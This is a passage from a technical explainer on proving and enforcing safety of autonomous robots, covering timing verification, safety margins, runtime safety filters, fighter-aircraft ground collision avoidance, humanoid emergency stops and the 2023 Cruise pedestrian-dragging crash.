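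*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a set of frequencies in a probabilistic model of the loop. To get these frequencies, the researchers ran the network on a representative set of images and counted how often it reported each position for each true position of the aircraft. A model checker then uses the model to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

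This scales to any network, because the model uses only the network's record of errors. But the model draws a new error at every step, as though errors were independent given the aircraft's position. Errors that persist from frame to frame, like those from the low sun in Pai's example, can take an aircraft off the taxiway where independent errors would largely cancel out. The calculated chance of leaving the taxiway may therefore be much too low.

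The proof can also leave out the camera and assume that the estimate is never off by more than a set limit, such as 0.5 m. It then covers any camera and network that meet this limit, in any weather. Whether the real camera and network meet it has to be shown separately, and for images nobody can show this by proof alone.

### Does the software keep time?

The corridor proof also assumes that the robot measures and decides every 0.1 s. A change in timing alone can reverse such a result. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, three tools proved that a network updating its command every 0.05 s brings a pendulum into the required range and holds it there. The immrax team, whose tool treats the network as acting continuously, found that the same network fails.

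A robot's software consists of many small programs that run side by side and wait for each other's data. Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues modelled the functional level of the Dala rover in *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots* and looked for deadlocks, actions in the wrong order and stale data. Stale data matters most for the corridor. If the module that builds the obstacle map writes it at time $t_w$ and the navigation module reads it at $t_r$, the map's age $t_r - t_w$ must stay below a limit, or the robot will steer using an outdated map of the corridor.

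A later project at LAAS, the Toulouse laboratory where the term "functional level" comes from, checked the timing itself. In *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots*, Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues (2016) automatically translated a wheeled robot's navigation software into a formal model. The software has four modules with nine threads, and the model includes the longest time each piece of code may take to run. A *model checker* then explored every order and timing in which these pieces could run.

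When each of the four modules was checked alone, all its tasks always finished within their periods. The most complex module has about 10.9 million classes of states, which took 18 minutes to explore. When the modules were combined, only one task, the motion planner, still met its period in every case. Tests of the modules on their own would not have revealed this problem, because the delays occur when one module has to wait while another uses shared data. No task could wait forever, and in one case doubling the period was enough to solve the problem.

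For the combined system, they proved two limits that a safety argument can use. The cycle from one position update, through a new scan, map and speed command, to the next position update takes at most 1.274 s. The speed controller ends within 72 ms of a stop request, and the model checker found a run in which 71 ms is not enough.

In the corridor, a delay like the first would matter more than the brakes. If the care robot took 1.274 s instead of 0.1 s to respond to what it sees, it would need a gap of 5.41 m instead of 2.36 m to an approaching resident to keep moving at 1.0 m/s. The limits also depend on assumptions by Foughali and colleagues, who gave every task its own processor core, which few robots can offer, and took the longest running times as given.

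Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations multiplies with every module. In *Statistical Model Checking of Complex Robotic Systems*, Foughali, Ingrand and Seceleanu (2019) found that their exhaustive checker could not handle a drone's navigation software, so they switched to *statistical model checking*, which simulates many random runs of the formal model and estimates how often a property holds. About 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the model is.

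This changes the claim from "every run meets its deadline" to "nearly every run does". It also requires an assumption about how running times vary below their maximum, whereas the exhaustive check allows any variation. One percentage point is also coarse for a loop that runs ten times a second, because if one cycle in 200 were late, the robot would be late about 180 times an hour.

### When the model is wrong

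Real brakes wear, residents sometimes run, and a laser range is never exact. The standard answer is to prove safety for a whole family of models, with a margin for each uncertain number. The corridor formula shows what this costs a robot that accelerates from 1.0 m/s for as long as it takes to react:

| Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| As before | 2.49 m |
| Measured gap may be 0.1 m too large | 2.59 m |
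| Robot may react one tick later | 2.90 m |
| Resident may approach at 2.0 m/s | 2.95 m |
| Brakes may deliver only 0.8 m/s² | 3.05 m |
| All four at once | 4.22 m |

None of these margins is excessive, but together they add 1.73 m. This is slightly more than the sum of the separate increases, because a fast walker covers more ground during the longer stopping time that weak brakes cause. In the corridor where somebody may step out 1 m ahead, the permitted speed falls from 0.44 to 0.18 m/s. At that speed, travelling down a 30 m corridor takes nearly three minutes. A manufacturer can recover some of the speed by measuring the brakes regularly or using a better sensor, either of which can justify a smaller margin.

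How large a margin must be also depends on whether the loop corrects errors or lets them build up. Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues compare two runs that start in the same state and receive different disturbances. If one step multiplies an existing difference by at most $L$, and the disturbances add at most $D$ per step, then after $t$ steps the runs differ by at most

$$D\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}).$$

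With $D = 1$ cm, $L = 0.9$ gives the 10 cm limit for the robot with the worn wheel, and $L = 1$ gives the 6 m it would drift in a minute without correction. With $L = 1.05$, the margin has to be 26 m after ten seconds, which is too large for any corridor. Robust proofs are therefore practical mainly for loops that shrink disturbances, or for machines like the care robot that can stop moving to keep disturbances from accumulating further.

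A margin also protects only against the kind of error it was designed for. A 0.1 m margin on every measured gap compensates for an imprecise laser. But if the detector overlooks a resident bent over her walking frame, the robot has no measured gap to apply the margin to, and it will accelerate towards her while remaining consistent with its safety proof.

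## Can safety be checked again at every control step?

A robot can check each command before carrying it out, even if the command comes from an unverified neural network. Checking only a few seconds ahead can keep a run of any length safe, provided the check establishes that the robot will still have a safe way to continue after the command. The check runs again at every control step, so it can use the gap the robot has just measured. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about brakes, people and sensors, which cause most of the difficulties.

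### A plan in reserve

A safety filter has to keep a system out of situations where failure has become unavoidable, as well as those where it has already happened. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

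Suppose that at some tick the care robot has a reserve plan, a series of braking commands that stops it without contact, however the resident moves within the assumed limits. When the controller proposes a command, the filter works out where that command could take the robot by the next tick and looks for a new plan from there. If it finds one, the robot carries out the command and keeps the new plan in reserve. Otherwise, the robot carries out the first step of the old plan, and the remaining steps become its plan for the next tick. Either way, the robot has a plan at the next tick, so if it had one at the start, it has one at every tick.

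Each check covers only the second or so that the robot needs to stop, because the robot meets the requirement for as long as it stands still. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove a general version of this argument. Their plan must avoid every unsafe state for a time $T_B$ and end in a *backup set*, a set of safe states that a known backup controller never lets the system leave. Checking the plan up to $T_B$ is therefore enough to show that the system can be kept safe at all later times.

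The argument needs several things to be true:

- The robot has a valid plan when the run begins.
- It can safely remain in the state where the plan ends, which some machines cannot do by stopping.
- The prediction allows for everything that may happen before the plan ends, including a slippery floor and the fastest resident.
- The measured state is correct, or wrong by no more than the filter allows for.
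- The filter finishes its calculation in time, or the robot continues with the old plan when it doesn't.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers have to verify the filter and the backup controller, but not the main controller, which proposes the commands. Verification therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it after every round of training. They add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller, which the filter should supplement rather than replace.

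### The robot at 2.4 m

The robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, a resident 2.4 m away is walking towards it, and the network outputs an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². By the next tick, the robot would be moving at 1.05 m/s and would need 2.23 m to stop, according to the safe-distance formula. The gap could be as small as 2.14 m by then, so the filter must not pass the command. The design determines what the robot does instead.

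The *Simplex* architecture runs two controllers side by side, an advanced one that is hard to verify and a simple one that is carefully built. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the designer works out the states from which the simple controller can always recover, and the system switches to that controller at the edge of this region. The paper's example of a simple controller backing up a complex one is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747. In the corridor, the simple controller brakes as hard as it can.

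If the resident has stopped walking, Simplex makes the ride uncomfortable because the robot brakes fully for one tick, passes the check and accelerates in the next, and brakes fully again in the third.

A *control barrier function* lets the filter change the command only as much as necessary. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is at least zero in the states where the system should remain and negative outside them. At every tick, the filter looks for the permitted command $u$ that is closest to the proposed command $u_{\text{nom}}$ and satisfies a limit on how fast $h$ may fall:

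$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x).$$

The left side of the constraint is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$. The right side lets $h$ shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha$ times its current value, so $h$ can approach zero but not cross it. If the dynamics are linear in $u$, as they are for most robot models, the optimization problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly. The function $h$ is a control barrier function only if every state has a permitted command that satisfies the constraint.

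For the corridor, take $h = g - d(v)$, the gap minus the distance the robot needs to stop. With the resident approaching at the assumed maximum of $V = 1.6$ m/s and brakes that deliver $b = 1$ m/s², the constraint on the acceleration $a$ becomes

$$a \ \le\ b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v+V} - 1\right).$$

Full braking always satisfies it as long as $h$ is not negative. At 2.4 m, $h$ is 0.3 m, and the result depends strongly on $\alpha$:

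| Filter | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|
| None | +0.50 m/s² |
| Simplex | −1.00 m/s² |
| Barrier function, $\alpha$ = 10 per second | +0.15 m/s² |
| Barrier function, $\alpha$ = 5 per second | −0.42 m/s² |
| Barrier function, $\alpha$ = 1 per second | −0.88 m/s² |

With $\alpha = 10$, the robot may hold 1.0 m/s until the resident is 2.36 m away, and then it has to brake almost as hard as it can if she keeps coming. With $\alpha = 1$, it has to start slowing down at 4.7 m but does so gently. (The formula assumes that the filter acts continuously. With $\alpha = 10$ and ticks of 0.1 s, the robot could end the tick 0.9 mm short of the distance it needs, so a real filter should check the end of the tick or keep a small margin.)

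### When no command satisfies the constraint

The filter works in the corridor because $h$ takes account of the brakes. If an engineer had instead required a gap of at least one second's travel, $h = g - v \times 1\,\text{s}$, then at a gap of 2.4 m, with $\alpha = 1$, the robot would have to brake at 1.2 m/s². Its brakes cannot do that, so the quadratic program would have no solution, even though the robot could still stop in time. With $\alpha = 10$, the filter would let the robot hold 1.0 m/s until the gap was 1.26 m, although it needs 2.1 m to stop for someone approaching at full speed.

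Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*, note that valid barrier functions become harder to construct as machines become more complex. A common workaround is to write the function for a simplified model and have a lower control loop make the real machine follow that model. Safety then carries over to the real machine if the tracking error decays faster than the filter lets the system approach the boundary. For the care robot, the wheel controller would have to remove most of any speed error within a tenth of a second if $\alpha = 10$, or within a second if $\alpha = 1$. Liu and Mallada relax the usual condition by letting the error grow for a while, as long as it shrinks enough within a fixed time. They tested this in a numerical example.

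Several constraints together can also be impossible to satisfy when each is harmless on its own. Agrawal and Panagou simulated vehicles flying in formation past 24 zones that they had to avoid, with tight limits on speed and turning. They compared three methods:

| Method | Entered a forbidden zone? | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program with barrier constraints | Yes | 9.49 s |
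| Repeated optimisation of the whole trajectory | Yes | 302.65 s |
| gatekeeper, which keeps a backup trajectory | No | 3.61 s |

When the quadratic program had no solution, the researchers relaxed the constraints as little as possible, and some vehicles flew into the zones. The filter also slowed the leading vehicle on a path already known to be safe, because the path approached a zone faster than the constraint allowed. The researchers acknowledge that the functions they used may not have been valid barrier functions. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what happens with unsuitable functions than of how barrier filters perform with good ones.

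### Attaching a backup trajectory

If nobody can write down the safe set, the filter can find out by simulation whether the system is in it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters that do this with a given backup manoeuvre:

- *Backup CBF* simulates the manoeuvre from the current state and uses the smallest safety margin along the way as its barrier function. A quadratic program then adjusts the command.
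- *Model predictive shielding* simulates one more tick under the original controller followed by the manoeuvre. If this trajectory is safe, the controller keeps control for that tick. If it isn't, the backup takes over.
- *gatekeeper* makes the same test for many switching times, up to a limit such as ten seconds, and keeps the longest stretch of normal operation from which the backup still works.

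Gatekeeper never overrides the controller in a state where model predictive shielding would not, because the switching times that gatekeeper tries include one tick.

Their main test resembles the care robot's corridor. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s must get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at 3.0 m/s. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall, so the backup manoeuvre is to drive there and wait. In a second test, a simulated car drives in a clear motorway lane, with another vehicle in the next lane and an empty backup lane beyond it. The table gives averages over five runs of each test.

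| Filter | Hallway: share of time under the original controller | Reached the goal? | Motorway: share of time under the original controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two filters kept the robot safe by sending it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so the robot never reached its destination. On the motorway, they moved the car into the backup lane unnecessarily. They accept a state only if the backup would work at once or almost at once, whereas gatekeeper also accepts states in which it will work a few seconds later.

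This advantage depends on predicting the surroundings. The obstacle in the hallway moves at a constant speed, so a filter can calculate where it will be in ten seconds. A resident who walks at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 16 m by then. If the filter must allow for all of these positions and its only backup is to brake, switching later never helps. Gatekeeper then does the same as model predictive shielding. At 2.4 m, both would reject the proposed acceleration and brake fully.

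A long stretch of normal operation also requires the filter to predict what the original controller will do. This is easy for the simple controllers in these tests. For a network that steers from camera images, the filter would have to predict the images too, or the network would have to commit to a path in advance. Kim, Menon and colleagues list further limits that all three filters share, mainly the quality of the backup manoeuvre and the accuracy of the model. They tested the filters only in simulation.

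### Making the controller supply the evidence

Each of these filters needs the resident's position, which in a modern robot normally comes from a neural network. Jackson and colleagues consider this the weak link for self-driving cars. Simplex has a simple substitute for the controller but none for perception, which therefore remains in the *trusted base*, the part of the system that must work for the guarantee to hold. Engineers try to keep this part small because verification is laborious. For seL4, the verified core of an operating system, about 10,000 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

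Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car, even with simple perception of its own, cannot be *verifiable*, *tolerant* and *sensitive* at once. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when necessary, and a sensitive one prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. In snow, a laser scanner picks up reflections from the flakes. A simple monitor that counts nearby reflections will either brake for snow or, with a higher threshold, miss a motorcycle that blocks only a few beams. A monitor that can tell snow from a motorcycle is too complex to verify.

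In *Certified Control*, Jackson and colleagues make the main controller supply evidence for each action it proposes. The controller sends the monitor a selection of sensor readings and a claim about them, for example that the path is clear for 12 m. The sensor signs the readings, so the controller can choose which to send but cannot alter them. The monitor only checks that the readings support the claim. A laser reflection from 12 m away shows that nothing blocked the beam up to that point, and enough such reflections across the path rule out any obstacle above a certain size. In snow, the controller can pick the beams that passed between the flakes. Jackson and colleagues tried the laser version on a race car and formally verified the check.

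In the corridor, this would help when the person detector misses the resident because she is bent over her walking frame. Her body reflects the beams at 2.4 m, so the controller cannot supply readings from farther down the path, and the robot brakes. The method would not detect a glass door, which lets the beams through, or a cable thinner than the gap between them. Someone could also step into a clear path, so the check still needs an assumed limit on how fast people move.

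Requiring evidence of safety also means rejecting many motions that may well be safe. In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) built a planner for robots in tight spaces whose motions must pass a separate checker. The checker must confirm that the robot's whole body clears every obstacle, that it can brake safely on the way and that it will stop inside the goal, for all permitted errors in tracking, delay and braking. With 15 seconds to plan and a tolerance of 5 cm at the goal, the planner produced certified motions for 61 of 139 tasks, compared with 44 for the baseline. The best outside planner they tried found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 of those routes led to a certified motion. Some of the rejected motions might have been certified with a better proof or more computing time. Zheng and colleagues add that refusing a new command keeps a moving robot safe only if it already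 has a valid reserve plan for stopping.

### Requirements that span several seconds

Some requirements concern more than the state at one moment. A care home might demand that whenever the gap is below 1 m, the robot's speed must fall below 0.3 m/s within one second. *Signal temporal logic* is a notation for such rules, and a monitor can use it to calculate a *robustness margin*, a number that is positive if a run meets the rule and negative if it breaks it. For this rule the margin is

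$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \max\Big(g(t)-1,\ \max_{t\le s\le t+1}\big(0.3-v(s)\big)\Big),$$

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. The minimum over $t$ expresses "whenever", and the inner maximum expresses "within one second".

Suppose the gap is 0.9 m. If the speed drops to 0.1 m/s during the next second, the margin at this moment is the larger of −0.1 and 0.2, so the robot meets the rule by 0.2. If the speed only drops to 0.5 m/s, the margin is the larger of −0.1 and −0.2, so the robot breaks the rule by 0.1. Comparing metres with metres per second is arbitrary, and an engineer would first have to decide what speed is equivalent to a metre of distance.

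The margin for a given moment is final only one second later, so to prevent violations the monitor has to apply the formula to predicted trajectories, such as each candidate in a filter like gatekeeper. A good margin so far does not mean a reserve plan exists. For example, if the rule is simply to avoid contact, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s and 0.4 m from a resident who is standing still has a margin of 0.4 m, but it needs 0.5 m to stop.

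### Experience with fighter aircraft

The best-known filter in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter aircraft. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The human pilot is the main controller, and according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the system contains no machine learning.

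Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue by Auto GCAS. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service. The rescues are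 strong evidence that the system works when a pilot is unconscious or disoriented. However, a count of rescues doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent or times it intervened when it shouldn't have.

Pilots call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives two conditions for avoiding one. The recovery must use the strongest pull-up permitted, and at its lowest point the aircraft must just touch the edge of a set buffer above the ground. So the system waits until the last moment when its backup manoeuvre still works. The designers intended it to act only after a human pilot would have done so. Waiting this long leaves only the buffer to allow for errors in the model or the position.

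Auto GCAS has an easier task than the care robot in one respect, because the terrain it must avoid does not move. According to AFRL, the system relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database. It would presumably not avoid a new mast missing from the database.

More recent flights tested a barrier-function filter on a full-size aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed one on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. The filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

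$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}.$$

$\lambda$ is close to zero when the aircraft is far from any limit, so the pilot flies as usual, and it rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 tests over five flights and tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity). The aircraft stayed above the minimum altitude, below the maximum and out of the forbidden airspace.

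The load factor exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The filter had limited the command, but the aircraft responded with a lag that the simplified model did not describe correctly. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limit, and the filter began to act rather far above the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing with a stronger filter, but preferred to leave the pilot more control.

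The fourteen tests show that a filter based on a drastically simplified model (a point mass, with no wind) can hold a real aircraft close to several limits at once. But they used a human pilot and known limits, so they provide little evidence about a learned controller in a crowded corridor. Singletary heads a company that develops such software, so an independent repetition would be useful.

### Separate gates for plans and commands

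A filter on the motion alone cannot recognise a plan that is harmful for other reasons. The care robot might bring a kettle of boiling water to a resident with a severe tremor and keep a perfectly safe distance from everyone on the way. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, propose two separate gates for robots controlled by foundation models, large networks trained on broad data:

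- The *decision gate* examines the plan. It would reject a plan to put a soft toy on a hot stove and send the robot's planner back to find another.
- The *action gate* examines each motor command and changes it if it would break a physical limit. The filters described above can do this job.

They argue that neither gate can replace the other. A collision filter cannot detect when handing somebody a knife is dangerous, and a language model that judges plans is too slow to prevent a collision and may be wrong. Both gates should be separate from the model they supervise, so that engineers can test and update them independently and the model cannot bypass them.

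The division resembles the operational and functional layers of Bensalem and colleagues, and the title makes a similarly strong claim of necessity. The practical case is easier to accept, because the two gates check different things at different speeds and no current filter does both. However, if the decision gate rejects a plan while the robot is moving, replanning may take several seconds, which could leave the robot without a command. The action gate must therefore be able to stop the robot without waiting for a new plan.

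Together, the gates can also require larger safety margins than anyone intended. Suppose the decision gate allows only routes that stay 0.5 m from people, a distance that already covers braking and sensor errors. If the action gate adds another 0.5 m to cover them again, the robot may be unable to pass a resident in a corridor 2 m wide. Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest designing the gates together so that each margin is counted only once.

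### When the check uses the wrong numbers

A filter can calculate correctly and still fail because its inputs are late or wrong. Suppose the robot's measurements are one tick old and the resident is approaching at 1.6 m/s. The filter receives a gap of 2.4 m and allows the robot to hold its speed of 1.0 m/s, but the true gap is 2.14 m. By the time the robot starts to brake, the gap is 1.88 m. The robot needs 2.1 m to stop in time, so it touches her while moving at about 0.13 m/s. A sensor that overestimates the gap by 0.26 m has the same effect. Margins like those in the corridor proof prevent both collisions if they are large enough.

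The filter's calculation takes time too. In the hallway test, gatekeeper needed an average of 10.9 ms of each 100 ms tick, or 1.3 ms when it tested the switching times in parallel. On the motorway, Backup CBF averaged 27.9 ms of a 50 ms tick. These averages are shorter than the tick, but a guarantee must cover the longest calculation time. If the calculation might overrun the tick, the robot should start on the reserve plan when the tick ends without an answer.

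As in the corridor proof, no margin protects a resident the robot doesn't detect, and neither does checking again at every tick. Treating all unexplained space as occupied, as Certified Control in effect does, is safer, but it also makes the robot stop for reflections and dirty lenses.

Interventions can create new risks. On a motorway, emergency braking for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision, and the needless lane changes in the test by Kim, Menon and colleagues would have brought the car closer to traffic it could have avoided. Singletary and colleagues, whose filter enforced no limit on airspeed, report rapid losses of speed during some flights and suggest additional limits on pitch and angle of attack. The backup manoeuvre therefore needs as much testing as the controller it replaces, and the tests need to include people who will react to it, because recordings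 made without a filter do not show those reactions.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution monitor* might let the robot notice when an assumption has failed. It tries to detect inputs unlike those the network learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe that has to recognise traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's ODD, the conditions for which it is approved. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the network may have seen too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data, because of how engineers set up the training.

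The monitor has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. If it measures only how far an image is from the training data, it will probably miss the last sign, because the data included similar images. It can also flag images that the network handles correctly. For example, a network trained on daytime images may work well at dusk, although nearly every image looks different. An alarm therefore means that the test results may not apply to this input, and the network can still be wrong when there is no alarm.

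Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a monitor runs at every control step. Suppose that one camera frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the monitor catches 95% of these frames but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones. In an hour of 36,000 frames, it raises about 34 correct alarms and 360 false ones. If the robot stopped at each alarm and the alarms were spread evenly, it would stop about every nine seconds. Requiring five flagged frames in a row before stopping would remove most of the false alarms if they are independent from frame to frame, but a robot moving at 1.0 m/s travels half a metre in that time.

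An image monitor also does not check the brakes or the floor. These assumptions need their own monitors, which could compare commanded with measured braking or track how fast the residents walk. Such a monitor may raise the alarm too late. If a resident 2.4 m away starts running towards the robot at 2.5 m/s, the robot can detect at once that she has exceeded the assumed 1.6 m/s. Even if it brakes immediately from 1.0 m/s, it is still moving at 0.23 m/s when they collide.

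Monitors are more useful for conditions that change slowly. If the light in the corridor fades and the camera images begin to look unfamiliar, the robot can reduce its speed to 0.5 m/s before anyone comes near. It would then need only about 1.4 m to stop for the same running resident.

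## What if stopping is not safe?

If stopping is not safe, the machine needs another fallback, and whether that works can depend on what has already happened in the run. The care robot in the corridor avoids this problem because its wheels keep it upright with the power off, so its reserve plan can always end with the robot standing still. A robot that walks on two legs falls over if it loses power mid-step. A car can stop without falling over, but in San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car that had just stopped moved again to get out of traffic and dragged a pedestrian lying underneath it.

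### Cutting the power

The usual way to make an industrial robot arm safe is to disconnect its motors. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, take as their reference an emergency stop from Siemens, their employer. It has three parts, each with a calculated rate of dangerous failures:

| Part | What it does | Dangerous failures per hour |
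|---|---|---|
| Detection | Registers that somebody has pressed the button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation | A fail-safe controller processes the signal and orders the stop | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors (heavy-duty switches) disconnect the motors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |

Together these rates put the stop in the highest of the five performance levels of ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems.

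The rate for the contactors amounts to one dangerous failure in about 79,000 years of continuous use. Nobody has tested contactors for that long. Engineers calculate the rate from the number of switching cycles a contactor survives, the share of its failures that are dangerous and the share that monitoring detects, which is at least 99% here. Either contactor can cut the power alone, so the stop fails only if both do, and the calculation includes an allowance for causes that disable both at once. (Under a second standard, IEC 62061, the rate for the same two contactors is 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times as high, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the method.)

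A walking humanoid cannot reach a safe state by cutting power. Its safe state is standing in balance, which requires the motors, sensors and control software to keep working. The standards assume that a machine without power is safe, and Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the *fail-passive gap*.

Ding and colleagues built a work cell around a Unitree G1 to find out how much of the chain still works for a humanoid. The robot carries one-inch cubes between two stations in a space of 3 m by 1.5 m, and a light curtain, a row of light beams, guards the open side. If somebody breaks a beam, a fail-safe controller sends a stop message by radio. The protocol numbers each message, checks it for errors and sets a time limit, so the receiver can detect missing or corrupted messages. Engineers can evaluate everything up to this point with established methods, although Ding and colleagues have not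 yet calculated the failure rates for their cell.

Instead of contactors, a program on the robot's ordinary Linux computer receives the message and tells the balancing policy, which is the manufacturer's own software, to halt and stand. Nobody has a failure rate for this part, because the computer is not safety-rated hardware and a balancing policy has no switching cycles from which to calculate one.

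Ding and colleagues say the uncertified element is the interface between the receiving program and the balancing policy. That is a little too narrow, because even a perfect interface would pass the command to a policy that might let the robot fall. Their own list of limitations also includes the computer and the policy's transition to standing.

### Stopping in mid-step

For the wheeled robot, harder braking always means a shorter stop. But a humanoid that halts too abruptly may topple, so it has to stop as quickly as its balance allows. With both feet on the floor it can slow down fast, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step first.

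A simple model explains why. Treat the robot as a weight at height $h$ on a leg without mass, moving forwards at speed $v$. It comes to rest over its foot only if it puts the foot down at the *capture point*, which lies

$$v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of the weight, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot walking at 1.0 m/s with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, this is 27 cm. If the free foot can reach that spot, one step is enough. If the leg has only just left the floor behind the robot, or a cable lies across the spot, the robot needs more steps and more room. The same stop command, at the same speed and in the same place, can therefore work at one moment and cause a fall a fraction of a second later.

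Ding and colleagues drew up a time budget for the whole chain, partly from data sheets and settings and partly from measurements:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a time limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced stop | 0.3–1.0 s |

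The reported worst case is about 1.1 s, and more than 90% of that comes from the last two stages, which nobody can certify. But that total includes only 39 ms for the radio. A true worst case has to include the full 192 ms, which raises the total to 1.27 s.

The difference affects how far the light curtain must be from the robot. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so the distance must be at least 1.79 m for a response time of 1.12 s and 2.04 m for 1.27 s. The standard adds an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before it breaks a beam. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. Ding and colleagues limit this movement by restricting the robot's route and speed.

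They tested one kind of stop, the loss of the radio link. They switched off the access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would have a 28% chance of completing twelve trials without falling. They do not break down the results by phase of the step, and a full curve of stopping distance against speed is still to come.

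The standards for humanoids are also unfinished. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving about. ISO, the international standards organisation, had a working draft of a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, in June 2025 and a committee draft under review by June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026. The draft applies only to industrial environments, which ISO defines in a related draft for other mobile robots as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A balancing robot in a care home would therefore probably fall outside the new standard too.

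### Pulling over with a person underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crossed an intersection in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian was crossing the road ahead against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her back into the path of the Cruise car.

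The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened next in a partly redacted analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator together with a law firm's report. Cruise commissioned both. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that both documents present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, the sequence they give is damaging. Measured from the moment the car touched her, it runs as follows:

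- At 0.78 s before contact, she landed about 6.5 m in front of the car, which was doing 18.4 mph. Exponent calculates that a brake command at that instant would just have avoided her.
- At 0.25 s before contact, the car began to brake and steer away from what the software had registered as an unknown object.
- At contact it was doing 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her 0.23 s later.
- At 1.78 s it came to a stop.
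- At 1.83 s it set off again to pull over. It dragged her about 6 m, at up to 7.7 mph.
- At 5.8 s the software registered that one rear wheel was not turning in step with the others, and ordered a stop.
- At 8.8 s the car stood still, with the pedestrian under its rear.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software's response to a collision depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was.

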